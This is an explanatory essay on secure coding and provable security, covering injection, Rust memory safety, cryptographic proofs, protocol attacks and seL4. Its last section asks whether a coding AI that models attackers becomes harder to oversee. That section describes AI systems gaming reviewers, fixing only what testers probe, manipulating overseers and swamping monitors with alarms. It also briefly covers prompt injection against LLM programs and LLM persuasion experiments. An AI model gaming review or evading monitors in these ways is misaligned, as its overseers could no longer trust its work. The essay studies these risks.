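The guarantee has limits, because a placeholder can stand for a value but not for a column name. A programmer who lets visitors choose how to sort a list therefore has to pick the column from a fixed set. Some database libraries only imitate placeholders by cleaning up the value and joining it into the query text, so safety depends on the clean-up code. Still, a tool needs no information about attackers to search a program for queries built by joining text and reject them.

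### Memory errors

Programs written in C and C++ can make a similar mistake with memory. If a program sets aside room for 1,000 bytes and then writes 1,200, C doesn't stop it, and the extra 200 overwrite whatever is stored next. An attacker who controls those bytes can sometimes make the program run the attacker's code. Cybernews' *Google patches massive Android flaw* (2026) describes a critical flaw of this kind in the C++ code that makes preview images and thumbnails on Android phones. An attacker could exploit it without the owner doing anything, although nobody had published a working exploit and Google had not confirmed any attacks.

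Rust, a newer language for the same kind of work, checks each position in a list before using it and stops the program if the position is out of bounds. An attacker may still crash the program but can't overwrite the memory next to the list.

In a second family of memory errors, a program frees a piece of memory and later uses it again by mistake. By then the memory may hold something else, perhaps something an attacker put there.

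```
/* C: compiles */                 // Rust: does not compile
char *picture = load();           let picture = load();
free(picture);                    drop(picture);
show(picture);                    show(&picture);
```

In Rust every value has one owner. Once the program has given `picture` away to be discarded, the compiler rejects the last line because the name no longer refers to anything. It also rejects a reference that could outlive the value it refers to. The programmer learns of these bugs before the software ships, whether or not an attacker could exploit them.

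*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), which gives Google's latest published figures, reports that memory-safety flaws fell below 20 per cent of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, against an industry norm of about 70 per cent. The number of these flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so their share did not shrink just because other flaws multiplied. Google achieved this largely by writing new code in safer languages and leaving most of the old code alone.

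Vander Stoep also compares vulnerability densities. Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. Its five million lines of Rust had produced one, which Google caught before release, so the density is 0.2 per million. A rate based on one case is very uncertain, but even if the expected number were 5.6, the top of the usual 95 per cent range for a single observed case, the density would be about 1.1 per million, some 900 times lower than for C and C++. The age of the code is a bigger worry, because people have had much longer to find flaws in the old code. That might shrink the gap considerably, but it is unlikely to close a gap that large.

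Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, thinks programmers' skill is the real safeguard, according to *Microsoft élève Rust au rang de langage de premier plan* (2026), a French report on Microsoft's decision to give Rust the same standing inside the company as C++. Google's figures are evidence against this view. Many of the same people write Rust and C++ for Android, yet Google has to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Those figures measure general quality rather than security, but skill alone doesn't explain the difference.

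Rust programmers can mark a block of code as `unsafe` to do things that the compiler can't check. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is in such blocks. If those lines had the same density of vulnerabilities as old C++ code, they would contain about 200. Safe code relies on the unsafe code it uses being correct, which is not always the case. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reports that Microsoft's FORGE Lab used an AI-powered scanner to find several errors in the library that nearly all Rust programs use, some of which a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger. In one pattern, unsafe code was correct only if other code did not halt halfway through a job. Bae still thinks the safety model is worth keeping, because the errors are in a small amount of code that experts can examine and repair for everyone, whereas in C any line might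 contain one.

Safe languages also change what a repair requires. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google used AI, under human supervision, to replace giflib, an old C library for reading GIF images, with a Rust version. Differential fuzzing feeds large numbers of generated inputs to both versions and compares their outputs. This tests functional correctness by checking whether the new library behaves like the old one, while Rust itself provides much of the security.

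### Secure by design

Governments have taken up this approach under the name "secure by design". It means that software makers should remove whole classes of flaw before they sell a product, so that customers don't have to defend against them. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, has campaigned for it since 2023. The approach suits governments because an inspector can check whether a company uses parameterised queries and a memory-safe language, but would struggle to check whether its programmers have the right mindset.

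Google (2025) claims to have applied the same philosophy to a feature that lets Android phones exchange files with iPhones. Code that reads data from a stranger's device is an attractive target, so Google wrote it in Rust, and notes that CISA and the National Security Agency both recognise the language. It then did threat modelling and privacy reviews, had its own staff attack the feature, and hired the testing firm NetSPI to do the same.

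The extra work makes sense because the feature works only while the recipient's phone is set to accept files from everyone for ten minutes, and Rust's compiler can't help decide whether a stranger should be able to offer you a file. Google advises people to confirm the other device's name in person.

### What no rule can fill in

The parameterised query from the thumbnail service is still unsafe if the program takes the name from a box on the web page, because Ben can type `anna` and see Anna's files. He injects nothing, and the database runs the command as the programmer wrote it. The program should take the name from Ben's login instead. Kobzol (2026) makes the same point about Rust in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, noting that a programmer in any language can forget to restrict the administrators' page to administrators.

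These flaws seem to be common. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes how NOVA, an AI system built by the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported 14,090 vulnerabilities in 3,915 open-source projects. Only 4 per cent were memory or calculation errors. Broken access control was the most common flaw in PHP, Java and Python, which are widely used for web applications. The company hasn't named any of the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the count. Rules can still help with some of the other 96 per cent, which includes injection flaws, because some kinds of injection have mechanical remedies such as parameterised queries.

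Access control is harder because, as with the thumbnail service, the right answer isn't in the code. A page that returns a person's name, photograph and email address is useful in a company's staff directory but would be a serious breach of privacy on a dating site. A rule can forbid unsafe parsing of the request, but it can't determine which of the three items the response may contain. It can at most force somebody to decide, for instance by blocking any page whose programmer hasn't declared who may see it, and a programmer in a hurry can still declare "everyone".

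Good decisions require a model of owners and users, as repairing the thumbnail service did. Shostack acknowledges this in his 2008 paper. He thinks designers who fail to model users leave openings for phishing, in which a criminal poses as a trusted sender, and he calls helping engineers model users an open problem. The checklist is also little help with Schneier's ant farm, whose order card let anyone have live ants sent to anyone.

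### Did somebody else model the attacker?

Someone who thinks secure coding requires a model of attackers could say that the rules contain one, because experts thought about attackers when they wrote the rules and everyone else reuses that work.

A programmer who works through STRIDE's table of threats for each element borrows other people's experience of where software flaws tend to occur, but the table contains nothing about attackers' goals, budgets or habits. Shostack writes that the choice of threats came from an unpublished study by Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard of public vulnerability records and Microsoft's own security cases. He does not claim that the table is universally valid, since it reflects the problems for which Microsoft issues updates, and a company that builds web applications might want a different list.

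Advice based on other people's experience goes out of date. When Schneier (2008) linked to the paper on his blog, in *Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, one commenter compared the method to winning the last war, and another doubted that anyone could find all the threats in advance. Shostack replied that looking for black swans is fine once you have found the white ones, and that a brief look at almost any program turns up many boring problems that need fixing. This is sound advice on what to do first, but it doesn't address how to find the black swans.

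Parameterised queries and Rust's ownership rules don't become outdated in this way. Someone first had to notice that a name typed into a form could run as a command. Imagining an attacker who would do this on purpose surely helped, though this attacker, like Charlie, needed no personality. Parameterised queries also work against tricks invented later, because the rule doesn't refer to any particular trick.

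No such rule exists yet for programs built on language models. Such a program may give the model its owner's instructions together with a stranger's web page, which may also contain instructions. Developers can train the model to ignore the page's instructions, and can limit what the program can do if the model obeys them. But the model reads both as text, and nothing separates them the way the question mark does in the query.

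## Proofs of security against every possible attacker

A parameterised query is safe whatever a visitor types, and cryptographers try to prove the same kind of statement about much harder cases. They aim to show that a system follows its owner's rules for every action in A, the set of everything an opponent can do. Such a proof does not need a model of how the attacker thinks, because it covers every action in A. The hard parts are deciding what belongs in A and proving something about a set far too large to check item by item.

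### The indistinguishability game

Encryption is supposed to hide a message, but "hide" is hard to define exactly. An eavesdropper who can't read a message may still notice that it is the same as yesterday's, or work out which of two orders a general has sent. Listing everything eavesdroppers might want to learn would require a theory of their goals. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) avoids this by defining security through a game. For two parties who share a secret key, the game goes as follows.

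1. A referee picks a random key and tosses a coin to get b, which is 0 or 1. The adversary sees neither.
2. The adversary, which can be any program at all, makes up two messages of equal length, x0 and x1, and gives both to the referee.
3. The referee encrypts x0 if b is 0 and x1 if b is 1, and returns the result.
4. The adversary repeats steps 2 and 3 as often as it likes, and may base new messages on earlier answers.
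5. The adversary outputs d, its guess at b.

Its advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

Adv = Pr[d = 1 if b = 1] − Pr[d = 1 if b = 0]

A program that ignores the answers and guesses at random has an advantage of 0, and one that is always right has an advantage of 1. An advantage of 0.02 means the program is right 51 per cent of the time.

The adversary chooses both messages, which is more control than a real eavesdropper could expect. The definition therefore doesn't need to specify the eavesdropper's goals. A program that can't tell apart the encryptions of two messages it chose also can't tell an encryption of "attack" from one of "retreat", or an encrypted payroll file from another of the same length.

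A scheme fails this game if it always encrypts the same message to the same result. The adversary first submits "attack" as both x0 and x1 and keeps the answer. It then submits "attack" as x0 and "retreat" as x1. If the new answer matches the old one, b is 0, and otherwise b is 1. This adversary has an advantage of 1 after two questions, so any scheme that passes has to vary its output for the same message, for instance by mixing in fresh random bits.

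A scheme is secure if every adversary that runs in time polynomial in the key length k has a negligible advantage. "Negligible" means that for any polynomial p, the advantage falls below 1/p(k) once k is large enough. For example, 2^(−k) is negligible and 1/k^10 is not. The limit on running time is necessary because an adversary with unlimited time could try all 2^k keys.

To prove security against every possible attacker, cryptographers suppose that some program wins the game, and show how to use it to build a second program that breaks a simpler component, such as the block cipher, which scrambles data in blocks of fixed size. If nobody can break the block cipher, no program can win the game, including programs that nobody has thought of, so there is no need to examine attackers one at a time. The security of the block cipher is an assumption. In their textbook, Katz and Lindell make it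 a principle of modern cryptography to state such assumptions precisely and keep them as small as possible.

### Putting numbers on it

A statement about what happens as keys get longer can't be used to judge whether a particular key is long enough, so Bellare and colleagues also give a concrete version. They define a scheme's advantage function as the largest advantage of any adversary that runs for at most time t, asks at most q questions and sees at most a given amount of encrypted data. They count these resources separately because genuine encrypted messages are usually harder to get than more computing time.

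One of the schemes they analyse is cipher block chaining (CBC), a widely used method that mixes each block of the message with the previous encrypted block before scrambling it. Their bound comes to

Adv ≤ 2ε + (n² − n) / 2^L

Here n is the number of blocks encrypted under one key, L is the length of a block in bits, and ε measures how well an adversary with comparable resources can tell the block cipher from a random shuffling of blocks. The second term remains even if the cipher is perfect, because once enough blocks are encrypted, two of the encrypted blocks will match by chance. An eavesdropper who spots the match can calculate how the two message blocks differ.

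With 64-bit blocks, as in the old DES cipher, the second term is about 1 in 1,200 after one gigabyte. It reaches 1 at about 34 gigabytes, where the theorem no longer guarantees any security. With the 128-bit blocks of the newer AES cipher, the term is below 1 in 10^19 after the same amount of data. Bellare and colleagues also describe attacks that come close to the bound, so the limit is not just a weakness of the proof. An engineer can use the bound to decide how often to change keys without knowing anything about the attacker.

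The engineer still has to choose a value for t, much as a programmer storing passwords has to guess how much a thief might spend. The numbers can also be useless. *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (Herley and van Oorschot, 2017), a critical review of security research, cites extreme examples that the mathematicians Koblitz and Menezes found. For some recommended settings, the proof guaranteed only that an attack would take longer than a tiny fraction of a second.

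### An attacker who owns the network

Good encryption doesn't help if the protocol around it reveals the secret. To study protocols separately, Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, assumed that ciphers are unbreakable and gave the attacker control of the network. The attacker can intercept any message, alter it, replay it or send it under another name, but can't decrypt anything without the key. The attacker is also a legitimate user, who can start conversations with other users and be contacted by them. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, defends the assumption of perfect encryption on the grounds that no protocol could be secure without it, and that the aim is to find attacks that bypass encryption.

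In Dolev and Yao's first example, Alice sends Bob a secret encrypted for him, with her name unencrypted, and Bob confirms receipt by sending the secret back encrypted for her. Charlie, an attacker, intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with his own and forwards it to Bob. Bob then sends the secret back encrypted for Charlie, who can read it.

The remedy is to put the sender's name inside the encryption, next to the secret. Encrypting the secret once more before adding the name breaks the protocol again, although it seems safer. Charlie takes Bob's confirmation, which he can't read, and treats it as a secret of his own: he adds his name, encrypts it and sends it to Alice. She follows the protocol, so she decrypts it and sends him the contents as confirmation. That removes one layer of encryption, and a second conversation with her removes the other.

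For the simplest protocols, in which users only encrypt and decrypt, Dolev and Yao prove that a protocol is secure if and only if it meets two conditions. The messages must carry at least one layer of encryption under Alice's or Bob's key, and nobody may remove a layer of their own encryption when replying without also adding one. Bob breaks the second condition in the first example. A short program can check both conditions without anyone having to imagine what Charlie would do.

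### Lowe's attack, message by message

The Needham–Schroeder public-key protocol, whose flaw went unnoticed for seventeen years, is outside that simple class because its users also generate random numbers and compare them. Na stands for Alice's random number, Nb for Bob's, and {...}Bob for something that only Bob can decrypt. An honest run has three messages.

```
Alice -> Bob:    {Na, Alice}Bob
Bob   -> Alice:  {Na, Nb}Alice
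Alice -> Bob:    {Nb}Bob
```

Lowe (1995), in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, first reported the attack sketched earlier, which interleaves two runs of the protocol.

| Message | Contents | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alice to Charlie | {Na, Alice}Charlie | Alice opens a normal conversation. Charlie decrypts the message and learns Na. |
| 2. Charlie, as Alice, to Bob | {Na, Alice}Bob | Charlie encrypts the same contents for Bob, who thinks Alice is calling. |
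| 3. Bob to "Alice" | {Na, Nb}Alice | Charlie intercepts the reply but can't read it. |
| 4. Charlie to Alice | {Na, Nb}Alice | Charlie passes it on unchanged. Alice finds Na inside, as she expected from Charlie. |
| 5. Alice to Charlie | {Nb}Charlie | Alice returns the other number to the person she thinks sent it. Charlie learns Nb. |
| 6. Charlie, as Alice, to Bob | {Nb}Bob | Bob gets his number back and concludes that he is talking to Alice. |

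Charlie never breaks a cipher. The attack can do further damage because some people had suggested using the two numbers as proof of identity in later messages. Lowe points out that if Bob is a bank, Charlie can send him both numbers with an instruction to transfer £1,000 from Alice's account to Charlie's.

Experts designed the protocol, and other experts studied it afterwards. Someone had even published a proof that it was correct, but Lowe says in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996) that the proof was mistaken. The proof's method considered only trustworthy participants, and Lowe's attack depends on Alice choosing to talk to an untrustworthy one. Dolev and Yao had already allowed their saboteur to be such a participant in 1983.

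Lowe's 1996 paper shows that a computer can find the attack. He described Alice, Bob and the intruder as processes, each with a list of possible steps. The intruder can overhear or intercept a message, decrypt it if it is encrypted for him, write new messages with the numbers he knows, and replay messages he can't read. The rule was that Bob should accept a conversation with Alice only if Alice had started one with him. FDR, a program that checks whether a system can ever do something its specification forbids, searched the possible sequences of steps and found the attack in the table, a sequence of eight events after which Bob could break the rule.

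Lowe had already published the attack, so this was not a blind test of the program. But his description of the intruder lists a few elementary moves and doesn't mention relaying messages between two victims. The search found how to combine those moves into the attack. This is good evidence that finding a new attack doesn't always require an attacker's mindset.

After the repair, which adds Bob's name to his reply, FDR found no attack on a system with one Alice, one Bob and one run each. A bigger system could still have been vulnerable, so Lowe proved by hand that any attack on a system of any size would imply an attack on the small one.

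Even then, the result depended on unbreakable ciphers. Some encryption schemes that pass the game above let an attacker change the hidden message in a predictable way without reading it. With such a scheme, Charlie could turn Bob's name into his own inside the encrypted reply, and the repair would fail. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) proved the repaired protocol secure against arbitrary active attacks when its users implement it with standard encryption that has a suitable security proof.

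### Abilities the model left out

In the indistinguishability game, the adversary sees only encrypted messages. Someone attacking a real server can also observe how it responds to what they send and how long it takes.

In CBC, the server decrypts a block by unscrambling it and combining the result, bit by bit, with the previous encrypted block. An attacker who flips bits in the last byte of that previous block therefore flips the same bits in the last byte of the decrypted block. Messages rarely fill their last block exactly, so the sender pads them. Under a common rule, the padding is one byte with the value 1, or two bytes that each have the value 2, and so on. The server rejects the message if the padding is wrong.

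In a padding-oracle attack, the attacker has intercepted an encrypted block and can tell when the server rejects a message's padding. He repeatedly sends the server that block behind a block of his own, changing the last byte of his block each time until the server accepts the padding. The last byte has then almost certainly decrypted to 1, and since he knows which value he used, he can calculate the last byte of the original message. To find the byte before it, he tries to make the last two bytes both decrypt to 2. A byte has 256 possible values, so a block of 16 bytes takes at most about 4,000 attempts. The attacker never learns the key, and the server reveals only whether the padding is valid.

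Bellare and colleagues define a stronger game in which the adversary can also have any ciphertext decrypted except those the referee produced, and note that simple attacks defeat CBC in that game. The weaker game is therefore the wrong model for a server that answers strangers.

The stronger game isn't always enough, because in it decryption returns either the message or a single symbol for refusal, while real software may refuse in several distinguishable ways. Herley and van Oorschot give the example of a variant of SSH, the protocol that administrators use to control remote machines. Researchers had proved it secure, but their model left out differences in how real implementations report errors. Attackers could send small pieces of encrypted data, watch the reactions and extract a little information each time. TLS, which protects web traffic, had a similar weakness, in which padding errors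 changed how long the server took to respond.

Another attack measured how long computations with a private key took. According to Herley and van Oorschot, Brumley and Boneh recovered the private keys of a web server over a local network with a timing method that Kocher had already described. Timing and error behaviour are examples of side channels, ways a system leaks information other than through its intended output. The theorems were still true in all these cases, since they concerned an adversary who couldn't do these things, as defenders of provable security point out. They add that no science gives absolute guarantees. But some critics describe one such failure as a clever variant of the kind of attack that the proof was supposed to exclude.

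### A kernel with a list of assumptions

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. Its developers have proved mathematically that its C code does what a formal specification requires, and on some types of processor the proof extends to the binary code that the machine runs. They have also proved security properties. NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation behind the work, presented a theorem that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C don't let information flow between programs against the owner's policy.

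seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions. The hardware works as described and nobody has tampered with it. About 340 lines of assembly code for ARM processors are correct, and so are some 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. Devices that can write directly to memory, as many network cards can, are absent or behave properly. The proof that secrets stay secret also assumes that the model captures every channel through which information can travel, and the developers say they know this to be false. Timing channels are missing from it. Their advice to anyone with doubts about the proof is to "be worried about the assumptions".

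*Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains how a program with access to a secret could pass it to a spy program, even though the kernel gives them separate memory, because both use the same cache, a small store that speeds up access to recent data. The first program sends a 1 by filling the cache with its own data, which slows the spy's next reads, and a 0 by leaving the cache alone. The kernel can prevent this by giving each program its own part of the cache, or by wiping the shared parts and waiting for a fixed time before it switches programs. But Sison's group found that the Intel-type and Arm processors it tested had no instruction for wiping many of those parts, so software alone couldn't close every channel. An experimental processor now has the necessary features. The proof that the kernel prevents timing leaks is still in progress, and it will hold only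 on hardware that has these features.

Sison also reports that nobody has yet proved that the kernel's formal specification matches everything in its English manual for programmers, although proofs for some important cases are almost complete.

Such a proof is still much better than none, because the developers can give a sceptic a short list of places to look for flaws, instead of the millions of lines of code in an ordinary operating system.

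### Who decides what the attacker can do

Herley and van Oorschot argue that nobody can prove a real system secure in the everyday sense of being invulnerable to attack. A proof is a deduction about a mathematical object, and only observation can show whether a real machine matches that object. Because the observation is less rigorous than the deduction, the two together can't produce a rigorous guarantee. They object to the cryptographer Victor Shoup's claim that provable security rules out "all possible shortcuts, even ones we have not yet even imagined". They accept that proofs exclude important kinds of attack and, above all, concentrate doubt on the assumptions.

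Their objection counts more against careless descriptions of proofs than against the proofs themselves, since Dolev and Yao and the seL4 developers state their assumptions openly. But it matters for the argument over modelling attackers, because those assumptions include a description of the attacker. Herley and van Oorschot use key length as an example. A 128-bit key is safer than a 64-bit one only against someone who tries to guess it, and the extra length doesn't help against someone who steals the key from the machine that stores it. They write that relating a formal result to actual safety requires assumptions about what an attacker can and can't do, and that nobody can verify that attackers can't do something.

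Designers cannot assume that the attacker can do everything, because nothing is secure against an attacker who already has the key. Defences against lesser abilities also take time and money. Waiting for a fixed period at every switch between programs, for example, slows the machine down. Designers therefore have to leave some abilities out, and they can choose sensibly only if they have some idea of who the attackers are. seL4's assumption that nobody has tampered with the hardware is reasonable for a server in a locked room. It is less reasonable for a phone that the police have seized, or for a card held by a pirate-television customer who wants to defeat it.

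That judgement concerns real people, but it relies on a simple model of them, limited mostly to what opponents can reach, measure and afford. As with password hashing, the experts who write a library can make the decision once for every programmer who uses it.

The programmer can still undo that decision by accident. If the thumbnail service encrypts its web links with CBC and returns the error message "invalid padding", every visitor gains an ability that the encryption's proof may have excluded. To avoid this, the programmer has to know which abilities the proof excluded and notice that an error message can restore one of them.

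## Whether modelling attackers makes a coding AI less confined

A coding AI that knows why "invalid padding" is a dangerous error message knows something about what attackers can measure, and one that builds a sensible refunds page for an online shop knows something about cheats. Some people who worry about powerful AI would rather it knew nothing about cheats, or about people in general, because they think an AI that understands people is harder to check and could do more damage. If they are right, and if secure coding requires an understanding of attackers, then an AI that can write secure code poses a risk that one that can only write working code doesn't.

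### Knowledge, skill and action

A confined AI stays within the programming task, and it can do so in its knowledge, its skill or its actions.

How confined an AI's knowledge is depends on whether the AI has a model of humans and how detailed that model is. An AI needs almost no such model to repair the thumbnail service by refusing a list of internal addresses. But if it tells the owner to secure the cloud credentials first because intruders go for those first, it has a model of intruders.

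A skill is confined if it is useless for anything but its intended purpose. Hardly any security skill is confined, since knowing how to stop a visitor from fetching the organisation chart includes knowing how to fetch it.

Confinement of action concerns what the AI does with the access it has. A coding agent, a language model that uses tools to read, write and run code over many steps, might test its new filter by entering real internal addresses into the live service. If the filter has a hole, the agent could download a payroll file that nobody asked it to access.

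A system can be confined in one of these ways and not in another. A computer worm has no knowledge of people, yet it spreads to every machine it can reach. A locksmith could open most of the doors in town but opens only the ones they are hired to open. A chatbot without tools may know a great deal about people but can only answer them. So anyone who argues that an AI which understands attackers will stray from its task has to show that the knowledge gives it the skill to attack and that the skill leads it to act, and neither step is automatic.

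### The case for keeping AI ignorant of people

The case comes mainly from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay by Kumar and Garrabrant, who worked at DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), not coding assistants. Many plans for making such AI safe have it learn what people want from what they say, do and approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant want more research on systems that don't rely on this, though they don't claim their arguments are decisive.

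Kumar and Garrabrant ask the reader to imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its engineers first test it on invented data, and it produces good-looking designs with good arguments for them. If the AI knows about trains and traffic but has no model of human judgement, it couldn't have aimed at approval, so a design that looks good probably is good. If it has such a model, the design may only appeal to the judges. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

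Some invented numbers show how much this could matter for code. Suppose 60 per cent of an AI's programs are secure and a reviewer always passes the secure ones. If the AI has no model of the reviewer, an insecure program gets through one time in ten. The chance that a program which passed is secure is then

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 94 per cent

If the AI has learned what reviewers overlook, and its insecure programs get through eight times in ten, the chance is

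0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 65 per cent

The owner started at 60 per cent and has learned almost nothing from the review.

Even if an AI has no human models, engineers who reject every design that looks wrong and adjust the AI until its designs look right are still selecting for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is weaker, because it acts only when somebody adjusts the AI, while an AI with a model of approval can aim at approval in every design.

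In secure coding, the AI has to model attackers, while the person it might fool is a reviewer. But when the review is a mock attack, the testers try what attackers usually try. An AI that predicts attackers well can then also predict the testers, and it may fix only the vulnerabilities they will look for. A proof that the code is secure against a worst-case adversary avoids this problem, because a machine can check it without any human judgement.

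Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about mistakes in building the AI. They want every system that closely resembles the intended design to be fairly harmless, since engineers may build one of those by accident. OpenAI made such a mistake while training GPT-2, an early language model, on human ratings. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, and the researchers, who were asleep, found out only when training had finished. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned from the ratings what people disliked most and came to write only that.

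A coding AI could fail in a similar way without any model of humans. Reversing only its reward for security would make it write programs that work but have security holes, whereas reversing its reward for passing functional tests would make it write programs that don't work, which everybody would notice. Writing the insecure programs requires knowledge of security holes but not of people.

Of the problems with human modelling that Kumar and Garrabrant list, manipulation matters most to the dispute over security. An AI with a good psychological model could predict which mistakes people will make and which loopholes they'll overlook, then use those predictions to break into systems, hide its activity or mislead its overseers. Kumar and Garrabrant write that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". They add that if an AI accurately represents its owners' values,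 outsiders can use those values to make threats.

Their last two concerns are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system built to predict people might develop a part with its own goals. They think human modelling raises the second risk only slightly. Neither seems a serious worry for a model that predicts which files thieves copy first.

### Overseeing an AI teaches it about people

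Rohin Shah, another DeepMind researcher, accepts the point about manipulation but doubts that anyone can build a useful AI that knows little about people. Of all the things an AI could do, its owners want very few. Each bit of information about their wishes halves the possibilities, so picking one program out of a thousand takes about ten bits, and picking good behaviour in a complicated world takes many more. Having all those bits amounts to understanding people well, even if the AI's builders don't describe it that way, so an AI that understands people less will do the wrong thing more often.

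*Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is a transcript of a conversation in which each man shifted his position a little. Shah conceded that feedback on an AI's process, where a person reads its reasoning and marks which steps are acceptable, teaches the AI a lot about that person. Feedback on results, such as whether a program passes its tests, can contain almost no information about people. Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics AI by ten (he stressed that he had made the number up) but add only about 1 per cent in a sales AI, whose work is already about people.

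Leaving out feedback on the process is also risky, because the AI may then reason in ways nobody has checked. Garrabrant thought the two risks were different in kind and wanted people to study both. Shah thought the route with human oversight was over a hundred times more likely to work.

Shah's main claim was that how much an AI models people depends far more on the task than on the training method. Security tasks vary in this respect. Writing a function that stores passwords involves little modelling of people, as physics does, while writing a spam filter involves a lot, as marketing does. The thumbnail service is somewhere between them.

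Garrabrant's reason for avoiding human models had changed since the essay. He had emphasised the chance that a system that models people would slide into manipulating them, but now he worried that observers couldn't tell when this was happening. He thought that with twenty years of work, researchers might be able to look inside an AI and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. He had no hope of telling honest thoughts about people from manipulative ones. A ban on all thoughts about people might therefore be enforceable, even though a ban on only the manipulative ones wouldn't be.

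This version of the argument seems to apply more strongly to security than anything in the essay. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm whenever a coding AI reasons about deceiving someone. An AI that builds ordinary features, such as date formatting or list sorting, thinks about users but seldom about how to trick them, so an alarm would be rare and worth investigating. An AI that secures login pages reasons about deception constantly, because it has to consider fake emails, stolen names and harmless-looking links. Its overseers would soon stop looking at the alarms.

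Shah also pointed out that an AI's ignorance of people may not last. A very capable AI with goals would have reason to learn about the world, including people, and might learn quickly. He thought an AI confined to science would be the safer choice while it was only somewhat smarter than humans, but a much more frightening one beyond that. Garrabrant agreed that nobody should rely on ignorance forever.

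### The argument, premise by premise

Applied to secure coding, the argument runs as follows.

1. Writing secure software takes a model of attackers.
2. A model of attackers is a human model.
3. A human model widens what a system can do, above all by bringing it closer to manipulating people.
4. Making programs work takes no comparable model.
5. So a coding AI that is skilled at security is less confined than one that only makes programs work.

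People tend to leave out the fourth premise, but without it both AIs might be equally unconfined.

The first two premises are each true for some meaning of "a model of attackers", but seldom for the same meaning. Secure coding usually needs a list of weaknesses or a worst-case adversary, but neither is a human model. A model of how attackers behave is a human model, but a programmer can write a parameterised query without it. Both premises are true in the same sense only for work such as the refunds page, where the programmer has to guess what people will try.

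One objection is that a worst-case adversary such as Charlie, who broke Needham's protocol, is still an agent, and an AI could learn something dangerous from him. A participant in the 2021 discussion similarly suggested that an AI that had never heard of humans might still attack whatever agent was running it. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents in general scary, though less so than reasoning about people. Lowe's search program found Charlie's attack without representing anyone's beliefs or goals. An AI with the same ability to find attacks would be less confined in its skills, even if it knew nothing about people.

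The fourth premise is weaker still, because ordinary programming requires a model of the user. In *ToM-SWE*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a coding agent a partner dedicated to working out what the user wanted. (ToM stands for theory of mind, the ability to understand behaviour through mental states such as beliefs and wishes.) They rewrote the descriptions of 500 real software problems as vague requests and had a language model play the user, with one of 15 personalities drawn from the records of real developers. The agents could question the user and consult past sessions. With Claude Sonnet 4 writing the code, the agent with the partner solved 59.7 per cent of the problems and the ordinary agent 18.1 per cent. The paper's introduction gives slightly different figures, but the gap exceeds 40 percentage points in both sets.

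The requests were deliberately vague and the past sessions contained useful hints, so the evaluation favoured an agent that studied its user. Still, ordinary functional tests determined success. In a separate three-week trial, 17 professional developers accepted 86 per cent of the partner's 174 suggestions in whole or in part. Most of what such a partner needs to know is mundane, such as whether somebody prefers small edits or which library they like.

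A proponent of the argument can still make a narrower claim, that predicting strategic opponents is closer to manipulation than predicting users is. This claim has some merit. A user model helps an AI guess which library Anna wants, but an opponent model has to predict what someone will do if he believes a certain thing, and a defender may then lead him to believe it. The decoy server that Sysdig left running after the LMDeploy advisory, for example, was useful because an intruder took it for a real one.

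But much prediction of opponents is far from manipulation. One critic of Kumar and Garrabrant's essay imagined a police analyst who fits a simple statistical formula to old cases to predict which crimes detectives will solve. Nobody would object that this formula was close to one for committing the perfect crime. A fraud filter that scores orders by how often similar ones turned out to be fraudulent is equally far from manipulation.

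A model of the user may even be more dangerous than a model of an attacker. Zhou and colleagues' AI partner keeps a lasting record of each developer's preferences, habits and emotional states, and the developer is the one who reads the AI's code and decides whether to accept it. An AI trying to mislead its overseers would find a model of them more useful than a model of an attacker.

### Persuasion without mind-reading

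Some experimental evidence bears on whether a model of humans brings manipulation with it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, distinguish predicting a mind as a spectator from planning how to change it, and test the planning with a game. A persuader talks to a target who must choose one of three proposals and knows only some of the facts about them. The target initially prefers proposal C, but would choose B if it knew all the facts. The persuader wants the target to choose A, and can get this by revealing two particular facts and withholding others. In one version the persuader can see what the target knows and likes, and in the other the persuader has to ask.

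The target was a bot that answered questions honestly and changed its choice only when the facts justified it. When persuaders had to ask about the bot's mental state, humans succeeded 29 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's o1-preview was not reliably better than chance. When persuaders were shown the bot's mental state, o1-preview succeeded 78 per cent of the time and humans 22 per cent.

A follow-up paper, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), repeated this experiment with a newer model, o3. It won 6 per cent of its games when it had to ask about the target's state of mind and 65 per cent when it was shown that information. In a second experiment, people replaced the bot as the target and played a role with assigned preferences. When persuaders had to ask, o3 won 51 per cent of its games and human persuaders won 34 per cent.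 Showing o3 the target's state of mind did not significantly improve its results. In a third experiment, on people's own opinions, o3 again did better than the human persuaders.

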